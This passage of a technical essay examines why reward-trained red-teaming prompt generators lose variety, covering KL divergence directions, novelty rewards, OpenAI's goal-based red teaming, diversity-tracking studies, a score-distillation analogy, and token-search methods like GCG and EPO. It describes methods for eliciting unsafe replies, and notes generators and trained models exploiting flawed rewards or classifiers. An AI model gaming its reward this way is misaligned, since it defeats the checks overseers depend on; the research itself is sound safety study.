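| The only kind the generator writes | Mode-seeking KL, $D(q\,\|\,t)$ | Mass-covering KL, $D(t\,\|\,q)$ |
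|---|---|---|
| First (0.5) | 0.69 | infinite |
| Second (0.3) | 1.20 | infinite |
| Third (0.2) | 1.61 | infinite |

Minimising the mode-seeking divergence therefore selects a generator that writes only the first kind and leaves out half of what the target produces.

Another generator writes all three kinds in the right proportions, but 60% of its output is prompts that never succeed and have zero probability under the target. Its mass-covering divergence is $\log(1/0.4)$, or 0.92, while its mode-seeking divergence is infinite. Minimising the mass-covering divergence therefore favours this wasteful but varied generator, while minimising the mode-seeking divergence favours the narrow one. The example exaggerates the limitation, since a large language model can write three kinds of prompt, but a real generator still has to make some errors, and the choice of direction affects which ones.

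The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that supervised training minimises the mass-covering divergence from its training examples. The supervised generator in the Gopher experiment fits this pattern, with fairly varied questions and modest success. Its training examples were zero-shot questions that had drawn an offensive reply. Before duplicates were removed, these were samples from the tilted distribution at $b = 1$ (with $r$ as the score), because each question entered the set with probability proportional to $p(x)r(x)$. Supervised training only works here if plain sampling finds enough failures to train on. Reinforcement learning can start with fewer, but it learns from whatever the generator writes.

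Because the generator learns from its own output, it also gets little feedback on rare kinds of prompt. If it writes some kind 1% of the time, a batch of 16 prompts contains none of that kind in 85% of cases. Training then raises the probability of the prompts that succeeded, and the missing kind becomes rarer, however good it is, because probabilities sum to one.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, and argues that a KL penalty only pushes against it. In an idealised model of training, the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities grows exponentially. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. A prompt with a probability of 1% then gets 100 times its usual reward when it appears, which makes up for its rarity. This is one of several ways to train a generator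 to sample in proportion to a score.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead approximates the mass-covering direction within each group of outputs the model has just written. This should help keep one successful output from crowding out another in the same group, but it can't bring back a kind of output the model has stopped writing.

A stronger penalty does not always give more variety, though. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, reviews experiments in which researchers weakened or removed the penalty. This sometimes increased the range of problems a model could solve given many attempts, perhaps because the penalty also discourages solutions that the base model rarely produces. But weakening or removing the penalty also often made training unstable, and models learned to exploit flaws in the reward.

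### Rewarding prompts for being different

Hong and colleagues found no setting of the penalty that made a generator both successful and varied. Heavier penalties increased variety but reduced success. Raising the sampling temperature to as high as 2.0 helped only a little.

They then added a reward for novelty, which depends on how much a prompt differs from all the prompts the generator has written so far in training. One part compares wording, using Self-BLEU, and the other compares meaning, using *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that an encoder, a separate language model, computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Cosine distance is 1 minus that value. A third reward, for randomness in general, had little effect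 alone but helped when combined with the others.

When the task was to continue a text, the generator trained with novelty rewards succeeded about as often as one trained without them, and with models tuned to follow instructions it succeeded more often. Its prompts were also more varied on both measures. The researchers suggest that exploring more widely helped the generator find prompts that worked. They warn that the novelty rewards can dominate training if they are not weighted carefully.

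In a harder test, the generator found 196 prompts that drew replies the classifier rated toxic from a version of Llama 2 that its developers had tuned to avoid such replies. But two of the paper's examples read more like confused refusals than abuse. In one, which the classifier rated 94% likely to be toxic, the model politely told the user that becoming a doctor was not a realistic option. In the other, it denied that college football was a real activity. The generator may therefore have found failures of the classifier as well as of the model.

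A novelty reward also removes the fixed target distribution. The reward for a prompt falls once the generator has written something similar, so the optimum keeps changing. Hong and colleagues evaluated the prompts from all of training together, and such a collection can be varied even if the generator is repetitive at any given moment. This is a sensible way to build a catalogue of failures, but the prompts are not samples from any one distribution, so it is hard to estimate a failure rate from them.

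In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found that making test prompts more varied lowered their success rate. They had a language model produce a varied list of goals, each with its own yes-or-no check of whether the tested model's reply met the goal. They rewarded the generator when the reply passed the check and when the prompt stayed close to an example for that goal. In a further version, the generator made several attempts at each goal and earned more reward for attempts that differed from its earlier ones. The last version compared attempts only on style, after subtracting from each embedding the part that reflected the goal.

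The model under test was GPT-4 Turbo, and a moderation classifier labelled each reply as safe or unsafe. The diversity measure is based on cosine distances between the prompts' embeddings.

| Method | Success | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty rewards of Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
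| Rewards specific to each goal | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, plus a reward for differing from earlier attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, comparing style only | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The generator with the most varied style had a success rate 17 percentage points lower than the one trained for success alone. Results differed considerably between the three training runs of each version, especially for the novelty rewards of Hong and colleagues (69% ± 42). All the generators wrote at temperature 0, so the variety came only from the different goals and the successive attempts.

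The success column also overstates how well the methods work. When Beutel and colleagues counted only replies that met the specific goal, success was 15% with the goal-specific rewards and 3% with the rewards for differing from earlier attempts. The generators had mostly learned to get replies that the moderation classifier would flag, whether or not those replies met the goal. In a second experiment, where the goal-specific check was the only measure of success, all the trained generators succeeded 32% to 42% of the time and stayed nearly as diverse overall as plain prompting (0.20 to 0.21, against 0.23).

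Diversity scores can mislead as well. Prompts from the generator trained with Hong and colleagues' novelty rewards scored higher on diversity than prompts from generators trained for success alone, but they still looked fairly uniform to human readers. Generators could also raise their scores by adding arbitrary text, so the OpenAI researchers penalised long prompts.

### Tracking the loss of variety during training

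In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured variety after every update in three training runs. The generator was Qwen2.5-14B and the model under test was Phi-4-mini, both with publicly available weights. In each update, the generator wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 goals, and training favoured successful prompts over the others for the same goal. The reward depended only on success, and the KL penalty had a weight of 0.005. After every two generator updates, the model under test was also trained to resist the successful prompts.

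To measure variety, Tava had the generator write eight prompts for each of 26 other goals and computed an embedding of each prompt. Eight prompts form 28 pairs. Let $d_g$ be the average cosine distance over the valid pairs for goal $g$. Diversity retention compares these averages with those of the untrained generator:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\sum_g d_g(\text{trained})}{\sum_g d_g(\text{untrained})}.$$

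A value of 1 means the prompts for a goal are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of their spread. Success in the following table is the share of goals for which the first prompt worked against the original, untrained Phi-4-mini.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 8 updates | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Retention after 16 updates | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
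| Retention after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success after 8 updates | 42% | 4% | 35% |
| Success after 16 updates | 92% | 38% | 58% |
| Success after 24 updates | 85% | 58% | 77% |

All three runs lost more than a third of their spread while becoming far more successful. By the end, every goal had at least one working prompt among its eight, so ASR@8 (the share of goals for which this is true) was 100% and could no longer show any change.

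Diversity rose early in training before it fell. In run 1, retention rose to 1.41 after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In run 2, it reached 1.66 after the second update. One possible reason is that nearly all the early prompts failed, so training moved the generator away from its usual phrasing before any successful pattern could take over. A tester who measured diversity only in the early updates would have concluded that training increased it.

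Some of the later fall reflects longer prompts, because embeddings of long texts tend to lie closer together. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, retention at the end was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The study also stopped early, partly for budget reasons, after the results had started to look clear, which makes its confidence intervals too optimistic. The narrowing itself seems well supported for these models and goals, since it occurred in all three runs and in the much larger set of training prompts.

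Average distance is a crude measure of variety. Suppose eight prompts form two groups of four near-copies, with a distance of 0.4 between the groups. Sixteen of the 28 pairs are in different groups, so the average distance is about 0.23. Eight prompts that are each 0.23 from every other have the same average. In Tava's study, runs 1 and 3 both finished with a retention of 0.63, but 79% of the successful prompts in run 1 came from one broad family of phrasing, while those in run 3 came from four.

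A second study from the same month, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause. It compared the original set-up with one in which the model under test never changed and another in which the generator learned at half the speed.

| | Retention after 12 updates | Retention after 24 updates | Successful prompts after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
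| Original set-up | 0.89 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Model under test never changes | 0.50 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Half learning speed | 1.00 | 0.71 | 53% |

The generator's range of prompts narrowed sooner when the model under test stayed fixed than when it changed, and ended up about as narrow. So the narrowing did not depend on that model changing to block one kind of prompt after another. Slower learning mainly delayed the narrowing. Tava also ruled out the random selection of prompts for each update as the cause, and found that a few unusually large updates could not be the main cause.

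The evidence suggests that rewarding success alone would keep pulling the generator towards the same region of prompts. In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, the successful prompts were closer together than the full set of valid prompts. A new prompt was also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar prompt from the previous round had succeeded. These are only correlations, because Tava did not vary the reward or measure how each update changed the probability of particular prompts. Each set-up also had only one run, and two runs with identical settings already differed by 0.16 in retention after two updates. The successful prompts' advantage might even come from bias in the classifier, since no person checked its decisions.

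The overlap in three-word sequences between prompts for the same goal hardly changed during training, even though their embeddings moved closer together, so a measure based on wording would have missed the loss of diversity. The openings of the prompts did converge. Near the end of training in the original set-up, 83% to 88% of prompts began with the same four words.

Prompts with that opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. If the two groups had started out equally common and the generator had written each in proportion to its success rate, about 54% of prompts would have had that opening.

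## Score distillation as an analogy

Image researchers ran into a similar loss of variety. In 2022, they began using image generators to design three-dimensional objects, adjusting an object until pictures of it were probable under the generator's distribution. This method, *score distillation sampling*, optimises one object against a fixed distribution, much as a search for the single worst prompt does. A short derivation shows why it tends towards the distribution's peaks, and researchers have since tried several fixes.

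### Diffusion models and a second meaning of "score"

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. To train one, a program takes an image $x$, which is a long list of pixel values, and mixes it with random noise:

$$z_s = \alpha_s x + \sigma_s \epsilon, \qquad \alpha_s^2 + \sigma_s^2 = 1.$$

The noise $\epsilon$ has a separate standard normal draw for each pixel value, and $s$ is the noise level. At low levels $z_s$ is nearly the original image, and at high levels it is nearly pure noise. The model receives $z_s$, $s$ and usually a caption $y$, and learns to predict $\epsilon$. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise.

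The predicted noise, $\hat\epsilon$, also shows in which direction an image becomes more probable. If $p_s$ is the distribution of noisy images at level $s$, then

$$\nabla \log p_s(z_s) \approx -\frac{\hat\epsilon(z_s)}{\sigma_s}.$$

The left side is the gradient of log probability, which researchers call the *score*. "Score distillation" uses the word in this sense. The gradient has one component for every pixel value, whereas the behaviour score $r(x)$ is a single number.

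### How score distillation works

Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *DreamFusion*, wanted to create 3D objects from captions without any 3D training data. They described an object by parameters $\theta$ for its shape and colour, and used a renderer to draw it from any angle. Starting from random parameters, they repeated four steps:

1. Choose a random camera position and light, and render a picture $x$ of the object.
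2. Choose a random noise level and add noise $\epsilon$ to the picture.
3. Have the image model predict the noise, given the caption. The model is frozen, meaning that its own parameters never change.
4. Subtract the noise that was really added from the predicted noise, and adjust $\theta$ so that the picture moves against the difference.

The model tends to treat anything implausible in the picture as noise, so the fourth step removes it. Averaged over the random choices, the gradient is

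$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}\left[w(s)\,(\hat\epsilon - \epsilon)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}\right],$$

where $w(s)$ sets how much each noise level counts. Each object took 15,000 updates, or about an hour and a half on four specialised chips.

Poole and colleagues had first tried to minimise the image model's own training loss, but this did not give realistic pictures. Dropping one term from its gradient, which was also expensive to compute, gave the formula above. They then showed that the shortened version is the gradient of a weighted KL divergence:

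$$L = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\sigma_s}{\alpha_s}\,w(s)\,D(q_s\,\|\,p_s)\right].$$

Here $q_s$ is the distribution of noisy versions of the current picture, and $p_s$ is the image model's distribution at the same noise level, given the caption. This direction of the KL divergence is mode-seeking.

### Why it looks for peaks

The mode-seeking divergence has two parts:

$$D(q_s\,\|\,p_s) = -H(q_s) - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_s}[\log p_s(z)].$$

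A generator that writes many different prompts can reduce its divergence from a target by spreading out, because this raises the entropy $H$. A single picture can't. Its noisy versions form a Gaussian centred on $\alpha_s x$ with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, so for a picture with $d$ pixel values,

$$H(q_s) = \tfrac{d}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma_s^2).$$

Changing the picture moves the centre of the Gaussian but not its width, so the entropy is constant. That leaves the second part, which is smallest where the noisy pictures are most probable. Its gradient with respect to $x$ is the average of $\hat\epsilon$ times $\alpha_s/\sigma_s$, and the weight in $L$ cancels that factor. Subtracting $\epsilon$ doesn't change the average update, because the average of $\epsilon$ is zero, but Poole and colleagues found that it made the updates less erratic.

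Suppose every image is television static, with 12,288 pixel values (64 × 64 pixels in three colours) drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The most probable image, the equivalent of 100 heads in a row, has every value at zero, which is flat grey if zero stands for mid-grey. Nearly all samples lie between 109 and 113 units away from it. A perfect diffusion model for static would predict $\hat\epsilon = \sigma_s z_s$, which makes the average update proportional to $\alpha_s\sigma_s x$. On average, the updates therefore shrink the picture towards flat grey.

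Poole and colleagues acknowledged that the method was mode-seeking and that peaks in many dimensions are often far from typical samples. They hoped that working at many noise levels would help. This is reasonable because noise blurs the distribution, which removes narrow spikes that hold little probability and keeps broad regions that hold a lot. But blurring doesn't help with static, because flat grey stays the peak at every noise level.

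Blurring can also merge peaks that should stay separate. Suppose there are only two equally likely images, at −1 and +1 on a line. Adding noise turns them into two bumps centred on $-\alpha_s$ and $+\alpha_s$, each of width $\sigma_s$. Once $\sigma_s$ is at least as large as $\alpha_s$, the bumps form a single peak in the middle. Poole and colleagues suggest that a lack of distinct peaks at high noise levels helps explain why their objects varied so little.

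The caption also makes the target narrower. Developers usually exaggerate its effect with *classifier-free guidance*, which replaces the predicted noise with

$$(1+\omega)\,\hat\epsilon(z_s, y) - \omega\,\hat\epsilon(z_s),$$

where the second prediction ignores the caption. By Bayes' rule, this is the prediction that would belong to a distribution proportional to

$$p_s(z)\,\Pr(y \mid z)^{1+\omega}.$$

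This has the same form as the tilted distribution of test prompts. The base is the image model's distribution without a caption, the behaviour score is the probability of the caption, and $b = 1/(1+\omega)$. Image generators typically use an $\omega$ of 5 to 30. *DreamFusion* used 100, which gives a $b$ of about 0.01. Poole and colleagues thought such a high value was probably necessary because the objective is mode-seeking, which made objects too smooth at lower values. The correspondence holds at each noise level separately, so images sampled with guidance follow the tilted distribution only roughly.

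### Similar objects and extra faces

Objects made from different random seeds looked much alike, and often had colours that were too strong and surfaces that were too smooth. Poole and colleagues wrote that the lack of variety might be fundamental to the direction of the KL divergence. Alldieck, Kolotouros and Sminchisescu (2024), in *Score Distillation Sampling with Learned Manifold Corrective*, suspect more simply that the random noise averages out over thousands of updates, so little of the seed's influence survives. They got more varied images when they kept the noise fixed throughout a run in one part of a modified loss. Fixing it in the original method was often unstable, and they suggest that the image could then leave the range of natural images and move closer to an "adversarial example" for the caption.

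Another common fault is the *Janus problem*, named after the two-faced Roman god, in which an animal may have one face on the front of its head and another on the back. In one of *DreamFusion*'s tests, the simplest version of the method gave a bulldog several faces. That version also scored highest on an automatic check of whether coloured pictures of the objects matched their captions, because the check used one picture at a time. Adding "front view", "side view" or "back view" to the caption, depending on the camera position, improved the shapes.

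*Taming Mode Collapse in Score Distillation for Text-to-3D Generation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains the extra faces as a form of mode collapse. Suppose an image model draws cats from the front 70% of the time, from the side 20% and from behind 10%. Making each view of a 3D cat as probable as possible separately turns every view into a front view. The objective doesn't compare views with one another, and the entropy of each view on its own is constant.

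Their repair adds the entropy of all the views pooled together. Write $\bar q_s$ for the distribution of noisy pictures when the camera position is random. At each noise level, the new objective is

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log p_s(z)] - \lambda H(\bar q_s).$$

The pooled entropy is higher when the views differ, so the optimisation now favours a cat with a back. With $\lambda = 0$ the extra term vanishes, and with $\lambda = 1$ the objective is the KL divergence between the pooled views and the image model's distribution. In tests on 120 captions, people judged 55.83% of the resulting objects successful, compared with 15.00% for the original method. Setting $\lambda$ to around 0.5 worked best, because at 1 the surfaces lost detail.

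Nearly half of the objects still failed. One possible reason is that the target is biased. More entropy helps an object fit the target but doesn't correct that bias. Even if the pooled views matched the image model perfectly, the cat in the example would have a face in 70% of the pictures, which is too many for one cat seen evenly from all sides.

### Optimising several objects, or following one sample

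The entropy repair makes the views of one object differ. A user who wants several different cats needs variety between objects. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *ProlificDreamer*, therefore tried to fit a whole distribution of objects, in a method called variational score distillation. They optimise several objects together and train a second network to predict the noise in pictures of those objects. The update becomes

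$$\mathbb{E}\left[w(s)\,(\hat\epsilon - \hat\epsilon_{\text{objects}})\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}\right].$$

The first prediction pulls pictures towards those the image model gives high probability, and the second pushes them away from pictures of the current objects. In theory, if the optimisation converges, the objects are samples from the target distribution. The original method is the special case that puts all the probability on one object. Variational score distillation also worked with an ordinary guidance weight of 7.5, compared with 100 for the original method.

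In practice, the method needed so much computation that Wang, Lu and colleagues used at most four objects at a time, and only one in most experiments. Wang, Xu and colleagues point out that with one object the entropy is constant again, so optimising the objective again means looking for peaks. In their tests on 120 captions, the method succeeded 19.17% of the time, only slightly more often than the original. *ProlificDreamer*'s pictures have more detail, but with a single object this can't come from fitting a distribution. The learned second network and the lower guidance weight are likelier causes.

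Several objects can also end up at the same peak. Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2024), in *Repulsive Latent Score Distillation for Solving Inverse Problems*, argue that this happens when the objects start from the same place and each follows its own single-peaked approximation. For tasks such as filling in missing parts of a photograph, they add a term that pushes similar solutions apart. Giving this term more weight produces more variety but somewhat lower quality, much as the novelty rewards do for prompt generators.

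In *Diverse Score Distillation*, Xu, Srinivasa and colleagues (2024) instead make the optimisation imitate sampling. Some diffusion samplers use no randomness after the first step, so each starting noise leads to exactly one image. Xu and colleagues give each object its own starting noise and keep it for the whole run, so that the object follows the path a sampler would take from that noise. For 2D images, the result is identical to an ordinary sample if both use the same number of steps. A 3D object can't follow the path exactly from every angle at once, so they add a correction for drift.

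The comparison of the methods used 15 captions. FID measures how far the statistics of the pictures are from those of the image model's own samples, so lower is better. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, so a higher average between objects for the same caption means more variety.

| Method | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Original score distillation | 270.80 | 0.2695 |
| Variational score distillation | 269.22 | 0.3336 |
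| Score Distillation via Inversion | 247.98 | 0.2407 |
| Diverse Score Distillation | 251.40 | 0.4013 |

Score Distillation via Inversion also follows a sampling path, but it computes the starting noise from the current picture. Its pictures were the most realistic by FID and the least varied. The comparison suggests that following a sampling path improves quality, and that variety comes from choosing the path at random and keeping to it. Diverse Score Distillation still produced extra faces, which disappeared when Xu and colleagues switched to an image model trained on multiple views of objects. So increasing the variety between objects does not solve the separate problem of variety between views.

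Constant entropy can't explain every loss of variety in this field. Developers use related objectives to train complete image generators that need only a few steps, with a slower diffusion model as the teacher. Such a generator turns different noise into different images, so its entropy can change, but *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) reports that variety still drops. The objective resembles the mode-seeking KL divergence, and the generator can lower its loss by turning different noise into a narrower set of very probable images.

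Some of the variety lost in distillation can be recovered. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) trains only a small adjustment to the first step of a finished generator. This raised one measure of diversity by 37.1% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, although some measures of quality fell. *DistillAlign* (2026), a paper on video generation, lists other work that covered more of the target distribution by switching to the mass-covering divergence. These generators resemble the reward-trained prompt writers more than a single optimised object does, because both the generators and the prompt writers can produce varied outputs but tend not to.

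### The case for landing on a peak

Most of the repairs treat peak-seeking as the fault. Thamizharasan, Chatzis and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Mean-Shift Distillation for Diffusion Mode Seeking*, published at the computer vision conference WACV in 2026. They say that someone who wants varied images should sample them, because an optimisation that converges ends at isolated points, which cannot represent a distribution. The best it can do is end at points that fit the distribution well, so they propose aiming for the distribution's real peaks. They criticise the original method for missing those peaks.

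The example of a line with two images, at −1 and +1, shows how score distillation can miss both. Given a noisy picture, a perfect model's best guess at the clean one is a weighted average of −1 and +1, so it always lies strictly between them. Each update moves the picture towards the average guess, so even a picture that starts at +1, a real peak, moves inwards. At the noise level where $\alpha_s = \sigma_s$, the best position is 0, an image that never occurs. Thamizharasan and colleagues call such false optima "phantom modes".

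Their alternative uses *mean shift*, an older method for finding peaks. It draws samples from the distribution, averages them with more weight on those near the current picture $x$, and moves $x$ to the average. With Gaussian weights, this step always points uphill on a blurred version of the distribution and is zero at the blurred version's peaks. Samples near $x$ would be rare, so the method pulls the diffusion model's sampling towards $x$. The blur shrinks as the optimisation goes on.

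They tested the methods on points in a plane, where the true distribution is known. The results below use an exact noise predictor, which rules out errors from an imperfectly trained network. Precision is roughly the share of generated points that fall where the data lies, and recall is the share of the data that the generated points cover.

| Shape of the data | Ordinary sampling: precision, recall | Original score distillation | Mean shift |
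|---|---|---|---|
| Fractal | 0.97, 0.93 | 0.08, 0.03 | 0.92, 0.33 |
| Spiral | 0.97, 0.93 | 0.02, 0.03 | 0.99, 0.18 |
| Pinwheel | 0.97, 0.94 | 0.85, 0.03 | 0.99, 0.01 |

The original method missed the data almost completely on two shapes, though not on the pinwheel. For real images, the mean-shift results were closer to ordinary samples than the original method's were (FID of 114.12 against 198.90), but Thamizharasan and colleagues list only ten captions. To run mean shift on a large image model, they also needed two approximations that their theory doesn't cover.

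This is a good argument for anyone who needs one object. The recall figures also show its limits, because even a method whose outputs nearly all fell within the data distribution covered between 1% and 33% of it, while ordinary sampling covered over 90%.

### From images to prompts

The score-distillation papers are about images and 3D objects, and none extends the argument to prompts for language models. Alldieck and colleagues' remark about adversarial examples comes closest, but it concerns pictures that satisfy a caption without looking natural. *eliciting bad contexts*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the prompt problem similarly, as finding a string that makes a model produce a bad result. The correspondence in the following table is an inference from the shared mathematics, not a result from any of these sources.

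| Score distillation | Prompt search |
|---|---|
| One 3D object | One prompt |
| Image model without a caption | Base distribution $p(x)$ |
| Probability of the caption given the picture | Behaviour score $r(x)$ |
| $1+\omega$, from the guidance weight | $1/b$ |
| Runs with different random seeds | Separate runs of the search |
| Views of one object | Prompts in one test set |

The entropy argument also applies exactly to prompts, where it is simpler. A generator that always writes the same prompt $x$ has zero entropy, so its mode-seeking divergence from the tilted distribution $t$ is $-\log t(x)$, which is smallest where $t$ is highest.

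The Janus problem has a counterpart in test sets. If a tester optimises a hundred prompts separately for the same objective, all hundred can end up with the same wording, just as every view of the cat became a face. Rewarding each prompt for differing from earlier ones helps prevent this, much as the pooled entropy does for the views.

Optimising against an automatic judge is also risky in both settings. Poole and colleagues rebuilt *Dream Fields*, an earlier method that optimises an object to match its caption, as scored by the image–text model CLIP. When the same version of CLIP was then used to pick the caption for each object, it was right 99.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% for real photographs. With another version of CLIP, the figure for the objects was 78.6%, and without surface colours it was about 1%. The objects were recognisable from the pictures on their surfaces but not from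 their shapes.

Other parts of the analogy are weaker. Image models work with continuous pixel values, so an optimiser can make a picture slightly more probable by changing it slightly. Tokens are discrete, and replacing one word can change a prompt's probability a thousandfold. A prompt search therefore has to try substitutions or work with some continuous stand-in for the text. Adding a little Gaussian noise to an image also has no obvious equivalent for a sentence, although some diffusion models of text use masked tokens instead. Raising $b$ makes the tilted distribution flatter, but it doesn't blur neighbouring prompts together.

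A peak also means something different for an image model, because the model assigns probability density, and where a density peaks depends on the scale used. Suppose the logarithm of a pixel's brightness follows a standard normal distribution. On the logarithmic scale, the density peaks at 0, which is a brightness of 1. On the ordinary scale, it peaks at a brightness of about 0.37. Either way, half of the samples are darker than 1. So storing brightness differently can change "the most probable image" without changing the images the model generates.

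A string has an actual probability, which doesn't depend on any scale, so "the most probable prompt" is better defined than "the most probable image". Which prompt is most probable still depends on what counts as one outcome. For 100 tosses of the biased coin, the most probable sequence is all heads, but the most probable *number* of heads is 90. Similarly, the most probable wording of a question need not belong to the most probable kind of question, because a common kind may have thousands of wordings, each of them rare.

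The similarity between results from different seeds may not carry over to prompt search. In score distillation it probably comes partly from blurring and averaging, and a search over discrete text may have neither. Separate runs could easily get stuck at different local peaks and return varied prompts, but these still wouldn't be samples from the tilted distribution. How often a search ends at a given prompt depends on how many starting points lead there, which may have little to do with that prompt's probability.

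## Searching for one high-scoring prompt at a time

A prompt can only change by whole tokens, so most searches for a high-scoring prompt work by replacing tokens. The program starts with a prompt, often a random string, and generates many versions that each differ from it in one token. It scores these versions, keeps the best one and repeats.

A 12-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allow 600,000 single-token replacements, so trying them all would be slow. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a widely used method from 2023, uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements will raise the score, then checks only a random selection of the promising ones. The tester needs access to the model's internals to compute these gradients.

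Ordinary language is a tiny fraction of what the program can reach. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, measured the *cross-entropy* of 12-token passages from a large collection of training text. Cross-entropy is the average surprise per token, or the logarithm of perplexity. The mean was 3.7, so the total surprise of a passage is about 44.4 and the typical set contains roughly $e^{44.4}$, or $10^{19}$, passages. There are about $10^{56}$ possible prompts of that length. Nothing in the procedure favours the $10^{19}$ unless fluency itself raises the score.

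### Adding a fluency term

Thompson and colleagues wanted readable prompts because they were studying what individual parts of a model respond to. While processing text, a model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. The researchers chose one *feature* at a time, such as a single neuron, and searched for prompts that made its activation $f(x)$ as large as possible. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), maximises

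$$f(x) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\log P(x),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ sets how much fluency counts. Greedy Coordinate Gradient is the case where $\lambda$ is zero and the program keeps one prompt at a time.

The best $\lambda$ varies from feature to feature, so EPO uses eight values between 0.1 and 10 and keeps the best prompt for each. In every round it makes 32 variants of each prompt, and any variant can replace the best prompt for any value of $\lambda$. Over 300 rounds it scores 76,800 variants, which takes about 200 seconds on one GPU. The search often gets stuck, so every 30 rounds EPO discards all the prompts but one and continues from there.

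The output is a trade-off curve (a "Pareto frontier") of prompts, from fluent ones with low activation to garbled ones with high activation. One of the curves is for a neuron in layer 17 of Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Applying the formula to the 12 prompts on that curve shows which one wins at three values of $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | Winning prompt | Activation | Perplexity |
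|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | STV is the best format on TV, the radio and | 0.13 | 30 |
| 1 | Theatre™ is the newest hit on TV, streaming online or | 2.84 | 66 |
| 0.1 | UCLA section, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA | 3.61 | 6,770 |

The second prompt has a far higher activation than the first and only about twice the perplexity. The third prompt's activation is another 0.77 higher, but its perplexity is about 100 times the second's. Thompson and colleagues treat a cross-entropy below about 6 (a perplexity of about 400) as within the normal range for passages this short.

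### Probable text is not representative text

Multiplying the objective by $n/\lambda$ doesn't change which prompt is best. It gives

$$\log P(x) + \frac{n}{\lambda}f(x) = \log\left[P(x)\,e^{f(x)/b}\right], \qquad b = \frac{\lambda}{n}.$$

The expression in brackets is the tilted distribution before rescaling, with the activation as the reward, so EPO searches for the peak of a tilted distribution. For 12-token prompts, its eight values of $\lambda$ correspond to values of $b$ between 0.008 and 0.83, and the trade-off curve approximates how the peak moves as $b$ changes. At $\lambda = 1$, one extra unit of activation offsets a prompt being about 160,000 times less probable.

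Fixing the length prevents the empty outputs seen in translation systems, but the highest-scoring prompt can still be atypical. Suppose a feature responds to requests for references. One stock phrase has a probability of one in a million and an activation of 5. Ten million other, differently worded requests each have a probability of one in a billion and an activation of 4. The stock phrase is more fluent and has a higher activation than any other request, so it scores highest under EPO at any $\lambda$. But sampling these requests from the tilted distribution at $b = 1$ would produce the stock phrase only about once in 3,700 draws.

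Thompson and colleagues also warn that the highest-activating prompts can give a misleading picture of a neuron. They ran EPO 60 times on a neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, and nearly all the prompts with an activation above 5 contained phrases like "for example" or "i.e.". Many other kinds of prompt activated the neuron at levels below 5. Anyone who looked only at the strongest activations would call it an "example" neuron and miss most of what activates it.

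The 60 runs also got stuck at very different local peaks, with the highest activation ranging from 2.4 to 10.2.

### ContextBench and the second meaning of "rash"

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 715 tasks for methods of this kind. In 205 of them, the goal is to activate a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into parts that each ideally correspond to one concept. In another 500, the goal is to write a new sentence in a short story that changes which word the model predicts later. The last ten involve models with hidden triggers.

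The benchmark compares methods on prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, which Graham and colleagues chose to match the range of human-written text. The lower limit is there because very low values often mean that a prompt repeats the same word. Language models predict repetition easily, as the loops in GPT-2's most probable text showed, so repetitive prompts score well on fluency alone. The upper limit is generous, at a perplexity of about 8,100, and the "UCLA section" prompt above would pass if the benchmark's models scored it as Pythia did. Even so, none of the story sentences from Greedy Coordinate Gradient fell within the range.

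In one story, a politician proposes a healthcare plan, and economists find it either "rash" or "sound". The task is to rewrite an earlier sentence so that the model predicts "rash". EPO produced a nearly meaningless sentence that mentioned shingles and a fever, which made "rash" more likely in the sense of a skin condition. The score measured only the probability of the word, so either meaning could raise it.

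Graham and colleagues checked 20 stories by hand for such shortcuts. EPO had inserted the target word in eight, used a second meaning in one, and reversed the sense with a conjunction in another. A filter can easily block the target word. Thompson and colleagues had already banned it in a similar test because the search often just repeated it. With the ban in place, the highest-scoring prompts for making Pythia predict "dog" began with "canine".

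Replacing one token at a time also makes it hard to reach a better sentence when two words have to change together. Graham and colleagues tried two ways of making larger changes:

- **Rewriting:** every 50 rounds, GPT-4o reads the current prompts and suggests more natural versions.
- **Inpainting:** every 15 rounds, the program keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation, plus some random ones, and a text diffusion model called LLaDA fills in the rest.

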